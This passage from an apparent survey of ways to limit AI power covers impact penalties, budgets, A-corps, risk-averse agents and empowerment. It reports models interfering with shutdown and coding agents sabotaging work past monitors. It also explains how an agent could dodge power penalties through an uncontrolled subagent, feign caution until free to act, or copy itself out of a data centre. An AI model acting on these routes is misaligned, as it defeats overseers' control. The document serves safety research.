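Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the shape of the penalty but replace the auxiliary goals with overseers, such as smaller language models. Each overseer scores the proposed action and a cautious default, and the penalty is the sum of the differences. They also let λ adjust itself:

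new λ = old λ + η × (harm − target)

With a target of 5% and a step size η of 0.1, one harmful action raises λ by 0.095 and each harmless action lowers it by 0.005. Nineteen harmless actions therefore cancel one harmful one, which holds the long-run rate of harm at about one in twenty.

In a text adventure game with moral choices, a target of 15% reduced ethical violations from 21.5% to 12.7% without reducing the reward. The results were less encouraging for a coding agent that sometimes had secret instructions to sabotage its work. With a target of 5%, the share of sabotaged work that got through fell from 55% to 5%. But the agent solved only 14.3% of the problems, compared with 29% without the penalty and 12% if it always took the cautious default, so the penalty removed most of the benefit of having a stronger agent.

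Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method controls an average and is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes. It has to observe harm before it can become stricter, so it would be too late to stop an agent that seized control at its first breach. The penalty also no longer measures power unless someone chooses overseers that check for it.

Other recent work also looks at the effects of single actions. *POLAR* (2026) scores an agent's tool calls by how reversible they are. A call with an exact inverse gets full marks, one that takes further effort or expense to put right gets less, and one that uses something up or affects the outside world irreversibly gets zero. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes POLAR as a guard that blocks calls which are hard to reverse. Such a guard would stop an agent from wiping a database but not from opening a second bank account,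 because the agent could close the account later.

In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents did each other favours that could harm an absent team. A penalty on such harm reduced its rate from 43.9% to 24.1% of the risky favours. The penalty also reduced the share of favours granted from 77.5% to 70.5%, so part of the improvement came from agents helping less.

### Power held by a subagent

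Attainable utility preservation measures what the agent itself could achieve. Stuart Armstrong argued in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* that an agent can therefore gain power through a subagent without being penalised for it. Suppose an agent builds a robot, gives it a goal and lets it go. The robot may collect money, keys and computers, but if it doesn't take orders from the agent, the agent can't use these resources for the auxiliary goals, so the agent's attainable values and penalty don't change.

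This only works if the agent gives up control of the robot. If the robot obeyed the agent's orders, the agent could achieve more, and the penalty would rise. The penalty would in principle cover Claude Code's subagents, which take instructions from a parent. Foster's child agents, which outlive their parent, are closer to the worrying case, because a parent that can choose their goals at the start doesn't need continuing control.

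The baseline affects how much freedom the second robot has. Under the stepwise baseline, an agent that does nothing always has a penalty of zero, so once the robot is running, the first agent can avoid any penalty by doing nothing, whatever the robot does. Only building the robot can incur a penalty, and Armstrong shows that an agent can keep this penalty low. The never-acted baseline still restricts the robot somewhat, because the robot's actions can change what the first agent is able to achieve. But the restriction is weaker, because it effectively prohibits using an ability rather than having it.

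An agent can't evade a penalty on losses this way. If it gives its only set of wheels to the robot, it is penalised because it can no longer reach places it could reach before. It avoids the penalty only if the robot will take it to those places on request, in which case it has kept its ability to reach them. Relative reachability therefore still protects against lost options, but it doesn't limit power. Naiff and Goel add that a powerful enough agent could do a great deal of damage while keeping its own ability to reach everything.

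An obvious fix is to add the subagent's power to the total, but this requires a definition of a subagent. Armstrong compares a robot programmed to roll straight past a button with a boulder rolling past it. The robot's program and the boulder's momentum both keep them from turning aside, so it is unclear why only the robot "could have" pressed the button. Naiff and Goel point out that an agent might also persuade a person to do the work. Few people would want the formula to treat that person as part of the agent.

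Another repair is to measure changes in the world instead of the agent's power. Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein proposed predicting the answers to billions of questions, such as the air pressure in Dhaka or the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange, and penalising the agent if its presence changes them. It then doesn't matter who causes the change. But someone has to choose the questions and decide how much each one counts. In one of Armstrong's examples, a slight shift in the Earth's balance alters the planets' orbits over a billion years, and on a measure of displaced mass this far outweighs killing everyone. This repair also doesn't limit power itself, since an agent could hold enormous power and pass the test until it used that power.

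Nayebi requires every subagent to inherit the parent's five values unchanged. This works in the model because creating a subagent is a labelled action, so the designers can attach conditions to it. The requirement doesn't cover a subagent that the agent builds from ordinary actions, or one whose values somebody later overwrites. Nayebi proved that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary modified agent will ever misbehave. The proof uses an agent that misbehaves only if some other program eventually stops, and no algorithm can always predict whether a program will stop. Inspectors can feasibly check a limited number of steps, so they could certify a subagent for an hour's work but not indefinitely.

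None of these repairs fully closes the gap. Inheritance seems most useful for agents that run inside a harness, because the harness can detect each request for a new subagent and attach the same limits, though the protection then comes mostly from the harness.

### Whose abilities the penalty measures

Attainable utility preservation has a more basic problem, even if the agent never builds anything. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes that this method and a related one protect the agent's own options. People benefit only indirectly, because an agent that can still pursue many goals can probably still pursue the one its designers should have given it.

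In the three-room example, these penalties can miss the power over the person that the agent gains by taking the key. Take three auxiliary goals, being in A, being in B and being in C, each worth 1 per tick, with γ = 0.9. If the agent picks up the key now instead of waiting a tick, it can get into C one tick sooner, which raises the attainable value of that goal from 6.56 to 7.29. The other two stay at 8.1 and 10. The total change is about 3% of the scale, so the penalty is tiny. The agent could have taken the key at any time, and in that sense it already had the power. Undiscounted relative reachability gives no penalty, since the agent can put the key back. Neither calculation includes the fact that the person can now enter C only if the agent allows it.

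The penalty can be just as small when people lose more power. If an agent that administers a network revokes everyone else's access and keeps its own, people lose most of their power over the network, but the penalty stays close to zero unless achieving one of the auxiliary goals requires their help. An agent that already has far more power than any human can also keep it without penalty. Penalising changes in an agent's own power therefore neither caps that power relative to humans' nor guarantees humans a minimum level of power.

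The scaling makes this worse as an agent grows more powerful, because the formula penalises percentage growth. Gaining 7 units incurs a penalty of 0.7λ when the agent can already achieve 10, but only 0.07λ when it can achieve 100.

Designers could choose auxiliary goals that depend on people, such as "the person gets into room C when they want to". But the agent would then measure its own ability to bring this about, which would be very high if it held the only key. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* instead first constrains harm to the people affected, then lets the agent pursue its own objective within that constraint.

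### One agent's power over another

Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, define the power of agent j over agent i as how much i would lose if j spent one time step doing whatever was worst for i and then went back to normal. This power counts even if j never uses it, so the measure roughly quantifies Pettit's domination. Each agent then maximises its task reward minus λ times the power that others have over it.

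In one example game, a player who chooses X gets 3 if the other player cooperates, but the other player can reduce this to 0. Choosing Y guarantees 2. The other player's power over a player who chooses X is therefore 3, so X is worth 3 − 3λ and Y is worth 2. Once λ exceeds one third, the player chooses Y, giving up a possible reward of 3 for a guaranteed 2.

Li and Dennis also trained pairs of agents to make soup in a simulated kitchen. The agents made nine soups in the fastest arrangement, but one cook used a shared pot, where the other could spoil the soup by adding the wrong ingredient. They made eight if each used a private pot further away. With λ = 0.25, the agents' reward fell by about 10%, from 104.9 to 94.4, while the power over each of them fell by about 60%. In a version where a wrong ingredient caused an explosion and a loss of 100,000 points, the penalty reduced that power from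 six figures to about 135, and the reward again fell by about a tenth. An alternative method, which inserted occasional sabotage into training, did not achieve this, probably because sabotage was too rare for the agents to learn from. *Robust Coordination under Misaligned Communication via Power Regularization* (2024) later applied the idea to agents that may receive misleading messages from their partners.

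The measure considers only one time step of hostile action, so it can miss a slow takeover. It also compares an agent's worst action with its usual one, so an agent whose every action makes someone lose 10 points has no power over them by this definition.

Whether the penalty protects people depends on whose power it reduces. Li and Dennis's agents reduce the power that others have over them. An AI agent trained this way alongside a human would have a reason to become less dependent on that human, and a person with an off switch has a great deal of power over its reward. To protect the person, designers would have to reverse the formula and penalise the agent for its power over the human. They would then need to measure how well things are going for the person. In the soup game, they could use the reward that both cooks shared. Outside such games, they would have to learn what the person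 wants or, as in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), measure the person's ability to achieve a wide variety of goals.

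## Fixed limits on resources, and agents that want little

A penalty on power in an agent's goal works only as well as the measure of power it uses. People can keep an agent's resources small without such a measure by giving it a budget and stopping it when the budget runs out, or by trying to build an agent that has little use for more. An agent that wanted little would have no reason to evade a budget, but nobody yet knows how to be sure they have built one.

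### Budgets set from outside

*Godseed* (Özkural, 2014) contains an early proposal for a fixed budget. Özkural thought fears about AI were overblown and considered it very unlikely that a badly programmed agent would wipe out humanity. But Özkural also examined a list of goals for a very powerful agent, such as maximising wisdom or energy production, and found that most could end badly if the agent cared about nothing else. An agent that only wanted knowledge, for example, might torture people to find out how much pain they can stand. In Özkural's view, the simplest safeguard is to confine the agent to a certain region of space, length of time and amount of energy. Once it has used these up, it may wait for a new command, which makes it only "semi-autonomous".

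Özkural added that the agent must not interfere with anything outside its region, but interference is much harder to define. An agent can spend a fraction of a cent writing a persuasive email that leads somebody else to spend millions.

Real agents work under narrower budgets, which different parties set and enforce.

| Limit on | Who usually sets it | Who or what enforces it | What it leaves open |
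|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | The account holder or the cloud provider | The provider's quota system | Using other people's machines |
| Spending | The account holder | The bank or card issuer | Anything free, borrowed or stolen |
| Running time | The operator | The harness or the host computer | Effects that continue afterwards, such as a program scheduled for next week |
| Copies | The developer or operator | The harness | Copies started outside the harness |
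| Permissions | The owner of each system | The system that receives the request | Harmful uses of permitted actions |

A limit is most reliable when the agent can't interfere with the party enforcing it. A card issuer can decline a payment even if the agent misbehaves or the harness fails. A limit on copies is weaker if only the harness enforces it, because an agent that gets into another computer can start copies there. Even a secure limit needs revising, because agents can do more with the same computing power as algorithms improve.

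Permissions, like money, can be given out in small amounts. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a scheme in which an agent with a master key issues digital tokens to its subagents. One token might let a subagent view a home network's settings but not change them, and another might allow purchases of up to $100. The bank or other service checks the token and rejects any request outside its scope. Companies already use similar tokens to control what each employee can do on the messaging service Slack.

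### Levels of autonomy

People can limit how much an agent decides without them, instead of limiting what it can use. Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face argued for a strict version of this in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). They ranked systems by how much the model controls what the program does. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, the model picks between branches, chooses which tools to call, or decides whether the program continues. At the highest, it writes and runs new code. They argued that the risks to people grow as people give up control, and that developers should stop short of the highest level. Coding agents have arguably reached it already, depending on how tightly the harness confines the code they write.

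Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang, in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), instead classify agents by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An operator directs the work, an approver steps in only when the agent needs consent, and an observer can do little more than watch and press an emergency stop. Feng and his colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as a design decision, so a developer can set it low even for a very capable agent.

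Neither scale measures resources. A fully autonomous agent might have five dollars and a sealed-off computer, while an agent that asks for approval at every step might manage a billion-dollar fund. Approval also protects people less as requests increase, because someone who must approve hundreds of steps an hour will probably stop reading them. A low level of autonomy therefore works best alongside a budget.

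### Laws against AI ownership

A more sweeping way to withhold resources is to deny software the right to own them. Idaho has refused legal personhood to AI since 2022, and North Dakota has excluded AI from its legal definition of a person since 2023. Utah has barred its public bodies from granting or recognising AI personhood since 2024. All three laws also cover animals and parts of the natural environment, so campaigns for the rights of rivers probably motivated them as much as worries about software did. Ohio's House Bill 469, as introduced in September 2025, went further and would have stopped AI systems from owning or controlling property, including bank accounts, and from serving as company directors or managers.

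A ban on AI personhood stops an agent from owning property, but not from controlling it. For example, an agent with a payment card can spend its user's money. An agent could also control property through a company. Arbel and colleagues note that many US states let people set up a limited liability company without disclosing who owns it. Wyoming and Tennessee recognise organisations governed by a "consensus algorithm", and the legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that existing law already allows software to control a company. A ban on control, as in the Ohio bill, would prevent more of these workarounds, but read literally it could also stop an agent from buying groceries for its user.

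Lynn LoPucki, another legal scholar, wanted to ban algorithms from running businesses, arguing that they would be useful mostly for crime. Arbel and colleagues, by contrast, think the law will be able to govern AI agents only if the agents can run companies that have something to lose.

### Whose budget it is

They start from the difficulty of telling agents apart. They imagine a person in 2030 who lets Claude speed up a home internet connection. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself, consults a model from OpenAI and sends small open-source models to examine nearby access points. Three months later, the FBI visits because one of these AIs used a defence contractor's network without permission. The small models no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the copy of Claude that approved the connection. A rule that gave each agent a budget would be hard to apply here, because it is unclear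 how many agents there were.

Agents are hard to count because they have no bodies, and a single conversation may run on chips in several countries. Two copies of a model may have different instructions and memories, while models from different companies may work closely together on one task. An agent can also have its model, instructions and memory replaced one at a time until nothing of the original remains. Inspecting the models doesn't show how many agents there are, since researchers can't reliably read a model's goals from its weights.

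Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identity, which ties each action to a responsible human, from "thick" identity, which divides software into lasting units with coherent goals. Thin identity is enough for suing a careless user, but thick identity matters when no human could reasonably have prevented the harm and the law has to give the agent itself a reason to behave. They illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If the authorities always punish Anna for what Betty does, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, Betty has no reason to stop. If the twins are equally happy whichever of them prospers, Anna will confess to Betty's crimes and give Betty her money before a court can take it. A spending cap on each agent likewise does little to limit a group of agents that share a goal, because they can pool their allowances.

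An agent's behaviour may also depend on what it counts as itself. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research, an AI safety group, in which some models interfered with a mechanism for shutting them down. These models interfered more often when told in the prompt that the computer held their only copy.

To avoid counting agents, Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which humans own and AI agents run. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. Each of its actions would need a digital certificate, and a public registry would record its human owners and the keys its agents use. Anything an agent did with the certificate would count as the company's act. A regulator could then set one budget for the company, however many agents ran it.

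Proponents of A-corps expect agents to group themselves by shared goals. Any long-term goal requires money, energy and above all computing power, so whoever controls these resources can influence an agent's conduct. Instrumental convergence, usually a reason to worry about AI, thus becomes a means of governing it. If an A-corp breaks the law, a court can take resources that its managers need. The managers therefore have reason to share their keys only with agents whose goals match theirs, and to give other agents narrow permissions. A-corps that trust the wrong agents will tend to lose their money and close, and the survivors will behave much like single agents.

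This seems plausible for agents that buy computing power openly. An agent that had copied itself out of its developer's data centre would have no company and couldn't offer sellers legal protection, so it might struggle to find anywhere to run. But it could steal computing power or find a seller who doesn't check its buyers. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary registration would not be enough and want penalties for businesses that deal with unregistered agents.

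The selection process is more worrying because it favours companies that gain and keep resources, and nothing in the basic design limits their size. Arbel and colleagues reply that the profits of automation will go somewhere in any case, and that voters could tax A-corps or limit their size according to their record of good conduct. The second measure would bring back an absolute cap, but it would now apply to a registered company.

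### When the budget is nearly gone

A shortage of resources can itself make an agent dangerous. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) models an agent whose budget rises and falls with its rewards. If the budget reaches zero, the agent stops for good, but it doesn't have to cover any loss beyond what it had left. The agent neither seeks nor avoids risk for its own sake. It maximises its expected total reward over a set number of rounds.

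In their example, an assistant answers a person with limited patience. The person's patience rises by 10 points if they are satisfied and by 1 if they are neutral. It falls by 20 points if they are dissatisfied and by 100 if they are very dissatisfied. The conversation ends if their patience runs out.

| Reply | Possible results | Average change with plenty of patience | Average change with 10 points left |
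|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | Always +1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 90% chance of +10, 10% chance of −20 | 7 | 8 |
| Very detailed answer | 95% chance of +10, 5% chance of −100 | 4.5 | 9 |

The moderate answer is normally best. But with 10 points left in the last round, the agent can't lose more than 10, so it gives the very detailed answer and leaves the person to bear any further loss. It does this in the last round whenever the person has fewer than 50 points of patience.

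With many rounds to go, low patience can have the opposite effect, because the agent would lose all its later rewards if patience ran out. Suppose these rewards total F points, whatever the person's exact level of patience. Asking for more detail is then worth 1 + F, and the very detailed answer is worth 9 + 0.95F. Once F exceeds 160, the agent prefers to ask vague questions and build up patience one point at a time. This simplification puts the switch too early, because the agent also earns more from a satisfied person in later rounds. In one set of policies that Jarne Ornia and colleagues calculated, the agent gave up the risky action between 100 and 200 rounds.

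Heavier penalties don't prevent the reckless answer. If the penalty for the worst result were 1,000 points instead of 100, an agent with 10 points left could still lose only 10. The designer has to reward a reply that cannot lead to the bad result, in this case by raising the value of a neutral reaction from 1 to more than 9. If every reply carries some risk of the bad result, there may be no set of rewards that rules it out.

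The model assumes a single resource, known probabilities and a perfect planner. It also fits some budgets better than others. A computing allowance that resets every night doesn't shrink when the agent does badly, so the agent has less reason to gamble with it. An A-corp's funds do shrink, and Arbel and colleagues want its owners to have limited liability by default. The threat of confiscation would then be weakest just before bankruptcy, when the agents in charge have little to lose and might gamble with other people's money. Regulators could require a minimum reserve and stop an A-corp from taking new risks well before its money runs out.

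### Why a modest goal can call for large means

An agent with a small goal may still want many resources. Suppose an agent cares only about delivering one report by Friday, so that success is worth 1 and failure 0. With its present resources, it will succeed 99% of the time. With a second data centre in case the first breaks down, it will succeed 99.9% of the time. The improvement is worth only 0.009, but the agent will take the second data centre if doing so has no downside for the agent. A third might raise the chance of success to 99.99%.

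A penalty of 0.01 for acquiring the second data centre would stop the agent from doing so, but then someone has to set a penalty for everything it might acquire. An agent told to accept any plan with at least a 99% chance of success could still choose one that seizes the city's power supply, because that plan also passes the test and the rule doesn't favour the modest plan over it.

*Quantilizers* (2016), by Jessica Taylor, proposes a way to make agents favour ordinary plans. A quantilizer starts from a collection of actions that is reasonably safe on average, such as what people usually do in the same situation. It ranks these by how well they serve the goal, then picks at random from the top fraction, q. Suppose there are 100,000 human plans for finishing a report, and only the highest-scoring one involves stealing data. An agent that maximises its score will pick that plan, while a quantilizer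 with q set to 1% picks from the best 1,000 plans, so its chance of choosing the theft is one in a thousand.

In general, the expected harm is at most 1/q times the expected harm of a random choice from the original collection. This holds for any kind of harm, even one nobody thought to define, which is a considerable advantage over an impact measure. But the designer needs a safe collection to start from, and there may be none for work that people have never done. One theft in a thousand choices is also a lot for a system that makes a million choices a day. The guarantee weakens further if the agent quantilizes one step at a time. With q at 10% for each of ten steps, a harmful sequence can become up to ten billion times as likely as it was among people. A plan that is harmless when a person carries it out might also be harmful when an agent does it a thousand times an hour.

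### Agents that prefer a small, certain payment

Another approach is to make each extra unit of resources worth less to the agent than the one before. Suppose the value of r units is

u = 1 − exp(−r/10)

A sure 20 units is then worth 0.86, while a 10% chance of 1,000 units is worth only 0.10, because even 1,000 units can't be worth more than 1. An agent that values every unit equally would choose the gamble over the sure 20 units, because the gamble brings 100 units on average. This agent would prefer even a sure 2 units to the gamble. It can be ambitious in other ways, as long as it values resources like this whatever its final goal is.

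Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a paper from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, recommends training agents towards a formula of this kind:

u(w) = 1 − exp(−αw)

where w is the agent's wealth, including expected future payments, and α sets how risk-averse it is. The technical name is constant absolute risk aversion, because the agent's attitude to a given gamble doesn't change as it gets richer. The idea is to pay agents to cooperate. An agent that valued resources linearly and thought it had a 50% chance of taking over the universe would want more than half the universe not to try. A risk-averse one would be much cheaper.

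Suppose the agent thinks a rebellion would succeed with probability p and leave it with nothing otherwise. It thinks people would keep a promise to pay it x dollars with probability q. A successful rebellion is worth almost exactly 1, so the agent cooperates if q × (1 − exp(−αx)) is greater than p. The payment therefore has to be more than

x = −(1/α) × ln(1 − p/q)

With α at 0.01 per dollar, this gives the following amounts.

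| Chance that rebellion succeeds | Chance that people pay | Payment needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | About $12 |
| 50% | 90% | About $81 |
| 50% | 51% | About $394 |
| 90% | 95% | About $294 |
| 95% | 90% | No payment is enough |

If the agent discounts future income at 10% a year, $394 is worth the same as a wage of about ten cents a day. Forethought suggests paying many times that, to allow for errors and because AIs may have interests that matter morally. It also suggests paying every running copy, since nobody knows whether copies of a model would care about each other's income. At ten cents each, a million copies would cost $100,000 a day.

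Such an agent would also respond strongly to fines. With the same α, it would turn down a 98% chance of unlimited wealth if the other 2% meant losing $400 it already owned. Risk aversion could therefore make the threat of confiscation far more effective against an A-corp.

More risk aversion isn't always better. Forethought compares a 51% chance of earning $394 with a 99% chance of stealing $10. An agent with an α of 0.01 prefers to earn the money, but one about seven times more risk-averse would steal. α could also be much lower than 0.01. An agent with an α of 0.000001 would be almost indifferent to risk when gambling with $1,000, but it would still accept about $3.94 million in place of a 50% chance at everything.

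Forethought argues that an agent this cautious could still be useful for jobs that involve risk, because the caution applies only to the agent's own resources. Hedge funds already employ traders who are cautious with their own savings, and use bonuses to encourage them to take more risk with the fund's money.

### Objections to risk-averse agents

The main limitation, shown in the table's last row, is that no payment works if an agent is more confident of winning than of getting paid, as a sufficiently powerful agent might be. Forethought expects weaker agents to come first, and hopes to buy useful things from them. People could learn what an agent really wants by offering it money to spend almost as it likes. They could also pay it for safety research, and hold back part of the fee until they can judge the work.

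But caution could also delay a rebellion until it is more likely to succeed. An agent that valued resources linearly might attempt a takeover with a 5% chance of success, fail, and alert everyone to the danger. A risk-averse agent with the same final goal would take its wages and wait. Whether that is better depends on what people do with the extra time and how much an agent's paid confession would alarm them, which is probably less than a failed takeover would.

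The desire for insurance can also return if a risk-averse agent cares about human welfare. Such an agent will care most about avoiding terrible outcomes, and might disobey an instruction that makes one slightly more likely. Forethought responds that paying the agent lets it soften such an outcome, which it values almost as much as preventing the outcome. If the agent expects to receive and use its pay in a fraction m of the catastrophes, it will accept an instruction that multiplies the risk by up to about 1/(1 − m), or ten if m is 90%. But if the original risk is tiny, an ordinary instruction might multiply it by a thousand, and m would then have to exceed 99.9%. Forethought therefore advises against combining this kind of risk aversion with the unrestricted goal of maximising welfare.

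Outsiders might also try to bribe an agent that works for ten cents a day. The formula gives some protection, because beyond a few hundred dollars the agent cares almost entirely about how likely it is to be paid. If the agent sees a 51% chance that its developer will pay $394 and at most a 50% chance that a stranger will pay anything, the stranger can't win it over with any offer, however large. For the same reason, a developer that broke its promises could quickly lose its influence over the agent.

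This plan depends on whether the training works when the stakes are real. Forethought argues that risk aversion is relatively easy to train, because trainers can calculate the right answer to any gamble, while they often can't tell whether a million lines of code follow the user's instructions. The plan can also still work if an agent ends up with the wrong final goal, as long as the agent is cautious about resources. However, trainers can't safely offer an agent a real chance to take over the world, so its caution has to carry over from much smaller gambles. An agent that already had large ambitions might also fake caution until it was free to act.

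### Early attempts at training

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to produce this kind of caution in four open models, two Qwen and two Gemma. They wrote short descriptions of a risk-averse character, including the formula with α at 0.01. They then trained each model to respond the way a copy of it did with the description in its prompt. The training used open-ended situations, such as managing a research budget, and left out the multiple-choice gambles of the main test.

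In one test question, the model has $70,000 in the bank and must choose between an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 and a 78% chance of gaining $890,000. If either gamble fails, it loses everything. The second gamble is worth nearly fifty times as much on average, but the formula ranks the first higher because it is less likely to ruin the agent.

The trained models became much more risk-averse. When the researchers changed the form of the questions, such as by replacing percentages with words like "likely", the best Qwen models chose correctly about 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46–57% for models trained directly on gambles. The older methods did as well or better with Gemma. The larger Gemma model tended to answer without calculating, and it was too cautious on every question designed to test whether it had learnt the right degree of caution.

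The caution carried over strongly to GPU hours in the Gemma models, and more weakly to lives saved and to a user's money. The weaker effect on money may not be a problem, since few people would want an adviser to apply this formula to their savings. All four models also developed an unintended stronger preference for immediate rewards. Dhoot and colleagues found that describing what the model is like worked better than describing procedures to follow, and that adding worked examples usually made the models less cooperative.

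These results show that training can change how models answer questions about gambles. The models had nothing real to gain or lose, so there is still little evidence about what a capable agent would do if it could actually seize resources.

### What developers tell their models

Anthropic and OpenAI have both written rules about power and resources, but neither tells its models to follow a formula. Under the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, Claude should not seek or keep power in unauthorised ways. It should also use any power it has with restraint, refuse power it shouldn't have, and cooperate with people who want to take power back. A separate firm rule forbids Claude from helping any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society. Anthropic says it also wants to avoid, for now, giving AIs high-stakes power that people could not later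 revoke.

OpenAI's *Model Spec*, in its late 2025 editions, lets the model pursue only goals that follow from its instructions and the document itself. The model must not adopt aims of its own, such as avoiding shutdown or accumulating computing power, data, passwords or other resources. For work with a lot of autonomy, the model and the user should agree on which subgoals the model may pursue, what costs and side effects are acceptable, and when the model must stop unless somebody renews its permission.

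The two documents differ slightly on the key in the three-room example. Anthropic's rule depends on whether somebody has authorised the agent to hold it. OpenAI's allows the agent to pick up the key as a step towards sorting the papers, but not to collect keys for their own sake, and the agreed scope could require the agent to put it back. Neither document sets a fixed limit on resources, so an agent that a user has authorised to run a large company can control a great deal of money and still follow both sets of rules.

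## Assistants trained to widen a person's options

Limiting what an agent owns or spends protects people only indirectly, because an agent with few resources can still lock somebody out of a room. Another approach is to measure how much people can do and train the AI to increase it. Most of this work uses a measure called empowerment, which was first used as a goal for robots and simulated creatures.

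### Influence in bits

In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv looked for a goal that would suit any creature in any surroundings. They noticed a common rule of keeping one's options open: chimpanzees seek status, people seek money, and good players of the board game Othello seek positions with more available moves.

To turn this into a number, they treat the world as a communication channel. The agent sends a message by choosing actions, and what it later senses is the message that arrives. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, meaning the most information that can get through:

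empowerment = the largest possible value of H(S) − H(S | A)

A is the agent's action, or a sequence of actions, and S is the state it senses afterwards. H(S) is the uncertainty about S, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows A. Both are measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. "Largest possible" means that the agent chooses among its actions with the probabilities that transmit the most information from A to S.

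Suppose a person has two buttons, one that turns a light on and one that turns it off. If the person presses each half the time, an observer has 1 bit of uncertainty about the light. Learning which button the person pressed removes all of that uncertainty, so the person's empowerment is 1 bit.

Now suppose each button has the other's effect 10% of the time. An observer who knows which button was pressed still can't be sure about the light, and the remaining uncertainty is −(0.1 × log₂ 0.1 + 0.9 × log₂ 0.9) = 0.47 bits. Empowerment is therefore 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. It is zero if both buttons work at random, or if there are a hundred buttons that all do the same thing.

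When the result of every action is certain, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach. On an endless grid of squares, an agent can reach 61 squares in five steps, so its empowerment is 5.93 bits. A box that the agent can push raises this to as much as 7.79 bits, because being on the same square with the box in two places counts as two states. But if the agent can't perceive the box, its empowerment is 5.93 bits wherever it starts. Like a simple count of options, empowerment doesn't reflect whether the differences between options matter, so a choice among 21 brands of detergent is worth 4.4 bits.

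In the three-room example, a person's options can be measured by counting only the rooms they could be in three ticks later. If the door is locked and the agent keeps the key, a person in A can end up in A or B, which is 1 bit. If the door is open, they can end up in any of the three rooms, which is 1.58 bits. The main attraction of the idea is that an agent trained to raise this number would open the door without having to know whether the person wants to go to C.

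However, the agent gets the same credit if it keeps the door locked and opens it whenever the person walks up. Empowerment depends on how the agent will behave, so a person with an obliging gatekeeper scores as high as a person with a key, though Pettit would call only the person with the key free.

### From a robot's goal to an assistant's

Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, proposed using the measure to protect people. Isaac Asimov's laws, from his science fiction, forbid a robot to harm people and require it to obey them and preserve itself. A robot can't apply these laws without knowing what "harm" means, and people disagree about that. Salge and Polani suggest three quantities instead: the human's empowerment for safety, the human's influence over the robot for obedience, and the robot's own empowerment for self-preservation. They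 intend these as a rough guide to behaviour alongside the robot's main job, not as a complete ethics. They tested them only in small demonstrations.

The first test with real people came from Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*. They add the human's empowerment to the assistant's ordinary reward:

total reward = task reward + c × human's empowerment

where c sets how much the second term matters. The usual alternative is goal inference, in which the assistant guesses what the person wants and helps with that. In a simulated grid, blocks trapped a person in the centre, and a robot that didn't know the person's goal could move them. Goal inference worked every time if the robot had two candidate goals and one was right. If the right goal was missing from the list, it worked 55% of the time, and if every square was a candidate, 50%. In the failures, the robot put a block on top of the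 real goal, and the person stood next to it for ever, giving the robot no further clues. The empowerment method always worked, but the person took 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.6 for goal inference at its best.

Exact empowerment takes too long to compute for live use, so Du and colleagues replaced it with a much cruder measure, the variance of the final positions after ten random sequences of actions simulated from each state. They had 20 people play Lunar Lander, a difficult video game about landing a spacecraft, with an AI copilot that could override their controls but couldn't see the landing site. Players landed successfully 17% of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33% with one that also got the empowerment bonus. The copilot with the bonus mostly kept the craft steady.

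When c was too high, though, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. Landing lowers the measure because a landed craft can no longer go anywhere it could have reached from the air. The measure also applied to the spacecraft, which player and copilot flew together, so the copilot could raise it without giving the player more control. Players rated their control higher with the better copilot, but the difference was not statistically significant once Du and colleagues corrected for the number of questions.

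Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) use a different approximation, called effective empowerment, in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*. It measures how much information the person's actions carry about later states given how the person actually behaves, rather than the largest possible amount. To estimate it, they train neural networks to recognise which later states follow from the present one, once with the person's current action as an input and once without it. The more the action improves recognition, the more influence the person has, and the assistant's reward is the size of that improvement.

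The three quantities can differ a great deal even for the two buttons. In this table, "off" counts as 0 and "on" as 1.

| Case | Empowerment | Variance after random presses | Effective empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable buttons, pressed equally often | 1 bit | 0.25 | 1 bit |
| Each button wrong 10% of the time, pressed equally often | 0.53 bits | 0.25 | 0.53 bits |
| Buttons that work at random | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
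| Reliable buttons, but the person always presses "on" | 1 bit | 0.25 | 0 |

The variance measure doesn't distinguish outcomes a person controls from outcomes due to chance, so it is safe to use only where chance plays about the same part everywhere, as Du and colleagues acknowledge. Effective empowerment accounts for chance correctly, but it scores a person who has firmly made up their mind as powerless.

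Myers and colleagues also proved a link between their measure and what people want. For a sufficiently patient assistant,

person's average reward ≥ (e ÷ β) × √(effective empowerment)

where e is about 2.718 and β describes how consistently the person picks better actions over worse ones. Raising effective empowerment therefore raises a minimum for the reward. But the average is over every goal the person might have, and the proof assumes that these goals are spread evenly over all possible states and that the person could eventually reach any state. Real goals are not spread evenly. Most people would rather be cured of an illness than stand in a particular corner.

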